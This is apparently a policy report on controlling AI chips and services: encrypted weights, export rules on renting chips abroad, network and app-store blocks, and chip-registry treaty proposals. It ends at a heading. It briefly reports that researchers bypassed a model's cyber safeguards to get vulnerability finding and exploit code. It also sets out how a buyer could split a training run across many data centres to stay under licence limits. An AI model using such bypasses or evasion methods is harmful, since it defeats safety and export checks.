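Encryption restricts only models whose owners choose to use it. A hospital that can't get the key to one model can still use its chips for any other model, whereas it couldn't run any model if the chips' operating licence expired. Developers also want customers, so they have a reason to approve every chip that is secure enough.

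This reply is convincing as long as each developer decides separately which chips to approve. It would be much weaker if the few leading developers all adopted the same list, or if a government made one compulsory. A new chipmaker would then have to get on the list before its customers could run the best models. Google, one of those developers, also designs AI chips, so it would be judging a competitor.

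### When the chip's holder is the attacker

Academic research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat confidential computing from Nvidia, AMD and Intel with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. AMD excludes some physical attacks on memory from the threats its system is meant to resist, and Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

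That exclusion is defensible in a well-guarded data centre, where an attacker would have to get past the staff or be one of them. Anthropic says it will rely on its computing suppliers for physical security for now. Apple goes further and X-rays its servers' circuit boards during manufacture, then checks a sample again after installation.

When the weights go to a customer's own building, the guards there work for the customer, whom the lock is meant to stop. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in five data centres, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 5 per cent. If the developer also sends the encrypted weights to 500 customers with the same risk, the chance rises above 99 per cent. The risk would vary a great deal between real customers, but a thief needs to succeed at only one site.

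The key server may not detect a stolen key, because a key taken out of the hardware still produces valid signatures, as Help Net Security points out. Once the developer learns of a theft, it can block the chip, but it can't recall the weights.

Confidential computing therefore seems fairly good at protecting weights from hackers and from a cloud company's ordinary employees. It is much less suited to stopping an untrusted customer from stealing a model while running it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND's two highest security levels for weights, which are meant to withstand groups up to the most capable states, require protection against physical attacks. Products that don't claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks don't meet that requirement on their own.

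### Weights that are already public

None of this affects a model whose developer has published its weights. In the example above, anyone could download 7, 2 and 9, so no chip would need the 5. Encrypting the copy on the developer's server afterwards would not change the copies on other people's computers. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues against releasing the most capable models because nobody can revoke or update the weights once they are out.

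A company can train an open model further on its own data and encrypt the result. This protects what the company added, but anyone can still run the original model.

Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that lag holds, even perfect encryption of a new closed model's weights would keep comparable abilities from the public for only about that long. That delay could still be useful. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, for example, companies would have four months to fix many of them before everyone could run a similar model. Encryption would also keep protecting the developer's own work from competitors.

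To restrict access for longer, governments would have to stop developers publishing comparable models, and some treaty proposals would ban training new open-weight models. Open models have strong support in the United States. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has championed them, and Axios notes that Nvidia benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips. Nvidia therefore has a commercial interest both in selling locks for closed models and in the spread of open ones.

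## Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an advanced AI chip can often rent one. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia legally imports 1,000 H100s. Customers anywhere can upload a program and data over the internet, then download the results. The chips never leave the building, so a location check would not flag them.

US export law, which developed around goods crossing borders, controls the sending of commodities, software and technology. Someone who rents a chip by the hour receives none of these, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say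 whether that included a foreign data centre with Chinese tenants. As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from one of the tenants, a Chinese company, had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a data centre there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home. If each server held the usual eight chips, the company was renting about 2,400, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

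IFP, a think tank that argues for tighter chip controls, projects that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

### Early attempts to close the gap

The Commerce Department first tried to reach these customers through American cloud companies. In January 2024 it proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) check, similar to the identity checks banks do. Cloud companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email, phone number and internet addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump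 revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty, and the checks never took effect. They would have covered the Malaysian servers only if an American company or one of its resellers had rented them out.

That same month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took a different approach by limiting how many chips could go abroad. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes how the rule divided the world into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained shut out. Each country in between could receive the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with Washington. A trusted American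 cloud company could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most advanced closed models, so a Chinese company that trained such a model abroad might have been unable to take it home.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS also warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. Exporters had to investigate red flags before shipping, but a tenant training a translation model could easily have given them a satisfactory explanation.

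The January 2026 rule that allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China also covers AMD's MI325X, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule's conditions appear in the Federal Register (2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also run rigorous know-your-customer checks to keep out remote users whom US rules bar from using such chips.

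A laboratory can test a chip before export, but the customer checks take place in China after the sale. The company doing these checks loses revenue when it turns a customer away, and US officials would have few ways to find out whether it had done them properly.

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could control remote access to chips as well as their shipment. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, offered the text in June 2026 as an amendment to the House's defence bill. The text defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US export jurisdiction. The access has to be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so carelessness counts.

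The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The bill was still pending in early December, and it is not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence package.

### The November 2026 rule

The administration then acted without Congress. It announced a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, when BIS published it. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

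Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese because the test is based on the ultimate parent.

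The limit is a combined speed score of 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, according to National Law Review. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have scored about three times the limit. The limit applies to the total a data centre provides to all such customers, so two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each from the same data centre would exceed it. Separate data centres that pool their computing power count as one.

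The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a Malaysian data centre imports chips for local banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, the data centre needs permission for the change (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

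Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's know-your-customer information, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls its tenants. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the forbidden use. A front company's easiest defence is to say nothing, but a seller who accepts that silence now takes on the legal risk.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also now maintains that the words "for an entity" in its 2023 rule have always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to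 close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*.

Operators have some reason to feel misled. BIS once advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and as recently as 31 May 2026 it told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise complied with export law that they did not have to stop using their chips (BIS, 2026).

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. Companies with American parents are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. A July 2025 draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted that smuggling would shift to other countries each time the US added countries to its list, and the rule lets the Commerce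 Secretary add more.

The data-centre limit doesn't cover recommendation software, such as the programs that suggest products in an online shop, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. It also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. This rule therefore stops a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Johor but not in Virginia.

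The legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. BIS can probably attach conditions to a shipment of chips, but its legal case is weaker when a foreign data centre bought its chips years ago and has only changed tenants. Nvidia has the money to challenge the rule, but CBS News reports that the company says it is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would explicitly authorise it.

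Enforcement may suffer because the Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, may not have wanted it. BIS's own announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* describes arguments between Commerce and other agencies over how hard to press China.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
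|---|---|
| KYC checks by American cloud companies, proposed January 2024 | Not in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed on 19 November 2026 |
| Conditions on chip sales to China, January 2026 | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not law |
| Data-centre limit and five-country licences, November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

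### What a cloud provider can see

A provider needs some information about its customers to bill them, and it can learn more from its own equipment.

| What the provider can record | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Who signed the contract and whose bank account paid | Whether the customer is a front or is reselling the capacity |
| Number of chips and length of rental | The most computing the customer could have done | How much of it went into one model |
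| Network traffic | Heavy, regular exchanges between chips suggest training; many small messages from outside suggest a chatbot | Which model, and what it is for |
| Power use | A high, steady load for weeks suggests training; a load that follows the time of day suggests a chatbot | Whether it is another long calculation, such as a climate simulation |

The number of chips and the length of the rental are the most useful of these, because the customer can't disguise them. Someone who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, even with the chips running nonstop. A provider can work this out from the invoice. Patterns in traffic and power are easier to fake, since a customer can run pointless calculations to fill the gaps. In the Malaysian case, the engineers also carried their data in by hand, so a provider watching for a huge upload would not have seen one.

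None of these records show whom the work is for. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions companies must now ask, including who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether an intermediary is training a model for someone else. Suppose a Dutch consultancy rents 1,000 chips and trains a model for a client in Shanghai. The rule covers this if the exporter has reason to know about it. But the provider sees a Dutch customer, a Dutch bank account and an ordinary training run. To find the client, somebody would have to read the consultancy's contracts or emails.

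Reading the customer's work may not reveal who the customer is, since weights and training code don't identify the buyer. It may also be impossible if the customer uses confidential computing, which hides the machine's contents from the provider. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence doesn't solve this problem either, because knowing which country a chip is in doesn't identify the person renting it.

### Splitting up a large run

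A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP shows how much computing a customer can hide by using several providers. With H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, it needs about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 32,000 chips for 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, the run would cost about $140 million.

If one provider supplies everything, it would almost certainly notice a single customer using 32,000 chips and about 40 megawatts, not counting cooling, for three months. With ten providers, each supplies 3,200 chips and bills the customer $14 million. The customer would stand out less, but a provider that knows the customer is Chinese would still be supplying more than four times the November limit.

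To stay under the limit everywhere, the customer would need 43 data centres with about 750 chips each. Each would have a medium-sized tenant paying a little over $1 million a month. But the 43 groups of chips would be training one model, so they would have to exchange corrections to its weights. If the model has 500 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a full set is 1,000 gigabytes. Exchanging corrections every 40 minutes would mean sending 36 terabytes a day out of each data centre and bringing as much back in. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its size or timing.

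A single provider might not find a burst every 40 minutes suspicious. Someone with the records of all 43 providers could notice that the bursts coincided, even if a different shell company had signed each contract. Under the November rule, the data centres might then count as linked, which would put them far over the limit. However, the licence requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows, and an operator could plausibly know nothing about the other 42. The customer's bigger problem may be technical, because the evidence that training works with such infrequent exchanges comes from much smaller models.

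A single data centre could host a smaller training run without reaching the limit. For example, 757 H800s, which have the same speed score as H100s, could have trained DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. The older rule would still apply if the developer used more than half of the data centre's computing power, but the developer could avoid this by renting from a larger data centre with other tenants.

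### The costs and the power to disconnect

Most tenants of foreign data centres have nothing to do with China, but to show this, the operator has to find out who owns them. It must also be willing to share what it finds with its chip supplier. An American hardware company could therefore hold the ownership details of a start-up in Jakarta that rents 16 chips. This is a real loss of privacy, though a smaller one than if providers had to inspect what tenants run on the chips.

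The checks are also harder on small providers. Suppose they cost $500,000 a year in lawyers, staff and company databases. A provider that rents out 1,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each takes in $17.5 million a year and would spend 3 per cent of it on checks. With 100 chips the share would be 29 per cent, and with 100,000 it would be 0.03 per cent. In the five listed countries, local companies also need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one.

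Investors seem to have expected the region to lose business. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which cites The Edge Malaysia. Malaysia had approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures".

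Some customers will look for a cloud that the rules don't cover. Under the 2024 proposal, they could have switched from Amazon or Microsoft to a foreign company. The November rule applies based on the chips, so it also covers foreign clouds that use Nvidia hardware, and customers would have to find one that uses Chinese chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that severe limits on American cloud companies abroad could help Chinese competitors gain business. The shortage of good Chinese chips probably keeps this risk modest for now, but it grows as those chips improve.

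Despite these drawbacks, a provider can cut off a rented chip within minutes. This works with every chip already in a data centre and needs no new circuits, licence file or secret key that the customer could attack. If the provider disconnects a hospital by mistake, it can restore the account just as quickly. By contrast, an operating licence that lasts 29 days could let a forbidden training run continue for weeks after a regulator had decided to stop it.

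Only a data centre's operator can close a tenant's account. US officials can't do it themselves at a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but they can threaten the operator with fines or the loss of future chips. An operator that gets half its income from Chinese tenants may still be slow to act.

Disconnecting a customer also does not undo the work already done. Developers regularly save copies of their weights during training. If the customer saves a copy elsewhere every hour, it loses at most an hour's work when the provider closes the account. A 1,000-gigabyte copy takes about 80 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. A customer disconnected 30 days into a 90-day run would have a third of the training done and could continue with another provider, if it found one that had 32,000 chips available and did not require the same information.

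## Blocking AI services by provider, app store and network

Most people use AI through a website or app that sends their questions to a model on a company's servers, so they never buy or rent a chip. A government can cut them off by telling internet providers to block the connection, asking an app store to remove the app, or ordering the company to refuse certain customers. Companies also choose to refuse some customers themselves.

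### Italy suspends ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking visitors from Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

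OpenAI checked each visitor's internet address, which usually shows the country, and blocked the Italian ones, so Italian internet providers did not have to block anything. Users can often get around this check with a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through a computer in another country so that it appears to come from that computer's address.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured how the sudden suspension affected programmers. It used public records of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italy with Austria and France. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. For example, if Italians published ten programs before the suspension and six after it, while the comparison group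 went from ten to nine, the estimated effect would be a loss of three programs.

Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release on a given day (a release is a finished version of a program that others can download). They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the suspension with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, half the average of 2.4 per cent. They found no significant effect over the next three working days.

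The paper's abstract describes this as a fall of around 50 per cent in the output of Italian developers, which is too broad. Total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly, and neither did two other measures of output. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Releases are also rare, and the 18,332 daily observations behind the main result include only about 440, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the same suspension reduced productivity by 8.7 per cent, using a different measure and a short period.

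The evidence that people got around the block is more convincing. Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked Google searches about VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a free network that hides where traffic comes from. They found a significant increase in the use of such tools in Italy compared with a weighted mix of other EU countries. Searches show interest rather than use, but *Beyond Code* found the same rise, and searches fell back once ChatGPT returned.

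Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that programmers published less because they spent time bypassing the block. Setting up a VPN might account for an hour of lost work, but it is unlikely to account for two days. Programmers also had alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

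### Three kinds of network filter

A government can also block an AI service without the company's cooperation by making internet providers filter traffic. Suppose someone types a chatbot's address, chat.example, into a browser.

1. The browser asks a domain name server, a kind of directory, where to find chat.example. The answer is a numerical address, 203.0.113.7.
2. The browser connects to that address.
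3. The browser and the chatbot's server agree on encryption. Their opening messages usually still show the name chat.example in readable form.
4. The conversation begins. The internet provider can see its size and timing but cannot read it.

A filter can act on any of these steps.

| Filter | What the internet provider does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Its directory gives no answer, or a false one | Does nothing to people who use a different directory |
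| Address | Drops everything sent to 203.0.113.7 | Also blocks unrelated websites at the same address, and the service can move |
| Traffic | Inspects passing data and cuts connections that show a forbidden name or look like a VPN | Needs expensive equipment and can cut off legitimate business VPNs |

China uses all three kinds of blocking in the Great Firewall, which blocks ChatGPT and many other foreign services. China also keeps a list of permitted domestic services. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to register it. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator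 can have it blocked.

Such a block can work well even though determined people get through. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), in which giving Chinese internet users tools for getting past the firewall did not by itself increase their demand for uncensored information. Italians had just lost a service they were already using, so they had a much stronger reason to look for a way around the block.

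### DeepSeek in the app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot app became one of the most downloaded in the world in January 2025, and privacy regulators soon objected that it sent users' data to China. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

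DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February, on the advice of the privacy regulator. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

German regulators had less success. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to withdraw its apps from German stores or meet the EU's conditions for sending personal data abroad. DeepSeek did neither, and it has no office in the EU, so a fine would have been hard to collect. On 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act. That article lets anyone make such a report, but the platform decides what to do about it. The app was still available in August. Google said it did not intend to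 remove it, and Apple had not responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

A report of this kind puts some pressure on a platform, which can become liable for illegal content that it knows about and leaves up. But under the act, a report establishes that knowledge only if the platform can see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Deciding whether Chinese law protects German users' data well enough requires such an examination. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should become "quasi-judicial arbiters" of such disputes. Google's refusal looks defensible on those grounds, though it left a regulator's finding without any effect.

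Where a store removed the app, people could no longer install it from that store, but the app stayed on phones that already had it. Removal also did not affect the weights of V3 and of R1, the reasoning model built on it, which DeepSeek had published and could not take back. By the end of January 2025, Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud. The availability of the weights did not undermine the privacy regulators' goal, because a hospital that runs R1 on its own servers sends no data to China. If the regulators had wanted to keep people from using the model at all, removing the app would have achieved very little.

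### Android developer verification

iPhone users in most countries can install apps only from Apple's store. Android, Google's phone software, has always let people get apps from other stores or directly from a website, which is known as sideloading. Google is now adding a check that applies wherever an app comes from.

Developers have to give Google their name, address, email address and phone number, upload an identity document, and register their apps. Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* (2026) reports that Google justifies this by saying malware is 50 times more common in apps from outside its store. Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026, and the check took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September.

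As of late November, Android's developer verification requirement applied in those countries to apps from seven distributors, including Google Play and the stores of Samsung and Xiaomi, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). Google plans to extend the requirement to every country from January 2027 and to every source of apps over several months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of installations.

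People can still install unregistered apps by connecting the phone to a computer and using a developer tool, or by following what Google calls the advanced flow. Techzine describes this as changing some settings, waiting 24 hours and restarting the phone. The delay is meant to protect people from scammers who rush them over the phone. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. Phones that Google has not certified, such as some of Huawei's, are exempt.

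Android apps carried digital signatures long before this. Developers made their own keys, which nobody had to approve, and a signature showed only that an update came from the same developer as the original app. Under the new system, the phone also checks whether the app is registered to a developer Google has verified.

Suppose a student writes an app that runs a downloaded language model on a phone, and offers it through F-Droid, a store for open-source software. Google used to have no say in this because the app was not in its store. If Google now refused or cancelled the student's registration, phones would reject ordinary installation of the app from F-Droid or any other source. Google could do this without contacting F-Droid or examining the app. A government could ask Google to block an app this way.

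According to Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* (2026), Google says it only confirms developers' identities and does not review what their apps do. F-Droid calls the requirement a threat to its existence and says it makes Google the gatekeeper for all of Android. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Google may intend only to prevent fraud, but the system would also work for other purposes. The advanced flow makes the veto much weaker for anyone willing to wait a day, so whether F-Droid's fears come true depends a good deal on whether Google keeps that option. The check also does not cover websites, so most people could still reach a chatbot through a browser.

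### Limits set by AI companies

An AI company that keeps its weights private can refuse a customer without help from an app store or an internet provider, because every request has to reach servers it controls. OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China, but developers there used its models through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it did not support. Chinese AI companies quickly offered to move the affected developers to their own models. Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud, so the effect depended partly on which company sold the access.

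A country block does not affect a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore began refusing companies controlled from countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. The rule covers any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those countries. Ownership is much harder to check than an internet address. A Chinese company might own 60 per cent of a Singapore firm that owns 60 per cent of a Dutch start-up. It would control both, although its share of the start-up would be only 36 per cent. Anthropic would presumably learn this from an honest start-up but not from a front company.

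### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defence partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

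The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
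- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both for everyone that evening. Checking internet addresses would not have helped, since a Canadian in Chicago counts as a foreign national. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

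Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says several weaker models could do the same. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. The government has not published its evidence, and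 Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards.

On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

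The order's legal basis was doubtful because the department had long advised that remote use is not an export, as Mondaq points out. The November 2026 rule on rented chips raises the same doubt, though less strongly, because it concerns hardware that was exported, while Anthropic's weights never left its servers.

No court settled the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued less than two weeks after the order. It said that losing Fable 5 did "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports. Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

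### Speed and accountability

| | Network | App store | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Hours or days, if the filters already exist | A day in Italy, while Germany's request failed | The same evening for Fable 5 |
| **Reach** | Most people in one country, and sometimes unrelated websites | New installations only | Every user of a closed model, but nobody running published weights |
| **Reversibility** | Easy, once every internet provider updates its filters | Easy, and installed copies keep working meanwhile | Easy, as Anthropic took one day |
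| **Accountability** | Depends on the country, and is very limited in China | The store decides, even when a regulator asks | The company answers to its own terms, or to a government order |

AI companies can cut people off faster and more thoroughly than app stores or network operators can, but not always precisely. In June 2026, a licence requirement for foreigners led one company to block Americans as well, because it could disable accounts much more easily than it could check users' nationality. More identity checks would make such an order easier to target, but every user would have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

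All three kinds of block are easy to reverse, which limits the harm from mistakes but also makes the blocks harder to challenge. The Garante publicly named the law it was applying and set conditions that OpenAI could meet, whereas the public learned of Lutnick's order from Anthropic's statement and from reporters who obtained the letter. Anthropic says it supports a government power to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law. That process would need very quick review, because an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it. A customer Anthropic turns away under its own ownership rule has even less recourse, because a private company can generally choose whom it serves.

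## Registering every AI chip: Plan A and the treaty proposals

The controls described so far each cover some chips, some customers or one company's service. Two groups have proposed covering every large collection of AI chips in the world, including those in the United States. Both worry about *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The AI Futures Project, a US non-profit known for its 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, wants to delay it until about 2040. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, wants to halt development until somebody can do it safely.

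### What Plan A would register

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US president proposes joint controls to China in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the AI race and would gain from an enforced tie.

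The blogger Scott Alexander sets out Plan A's main rules for chips in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He helped write the plan but is not one of its six listed authors.

| Who or what | Duty under Plan A | What the duty is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Register and accept inspections | Keeping a count of new chips |
| Buyers | Register, accept inspections and get permission to resell | Stopping chips from disappearing through resale |
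| Data centres | Register, accept inspections and defend themselves well against hackers | Making hidden work and theft harder |
| Chips | Eventually run cryptographic software that lets either the US or China halt them | Letting each side stop the other |
| Training | Publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and prove which code is running | Exposing secret or oversized runs |

Under this plan each rival could stop the other's chips, whereas an operating licence gives one regulator power over every chip. Alexander notes that the software might not be ready in time, in which case the two countries would start with cruder kill switches. The group also wants new data centres to be easy to destroy. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, describes the United States building in Mongolia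 and China building in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's machines there without bombing its home territory. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that might be attacked.

In *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them first. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as the processing performance of one H100. Within a year, governments account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, which is about 2,800 H100-equivalents or $18 million. New training stops in the meantime. Companies can keep running existing models, but each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for training.

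Training restarts in 2030, with nearly all research made public. A public list of the largest runs would be short enough to read. Epoch AI dates the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

After 2030 the two governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search people's computers for old ones. To keep AI from becoming concentrated in a few companies, Plan A would make developers publish the research behind each model, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable one. Alexander says the group expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Publishing research is a safeguard against monopoly, but it mostly helps companies with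 data centres, because someone with a good graphics card can run published weights at home but can do very little with the research behind a $10 billion training run.

### How much could stay hidden

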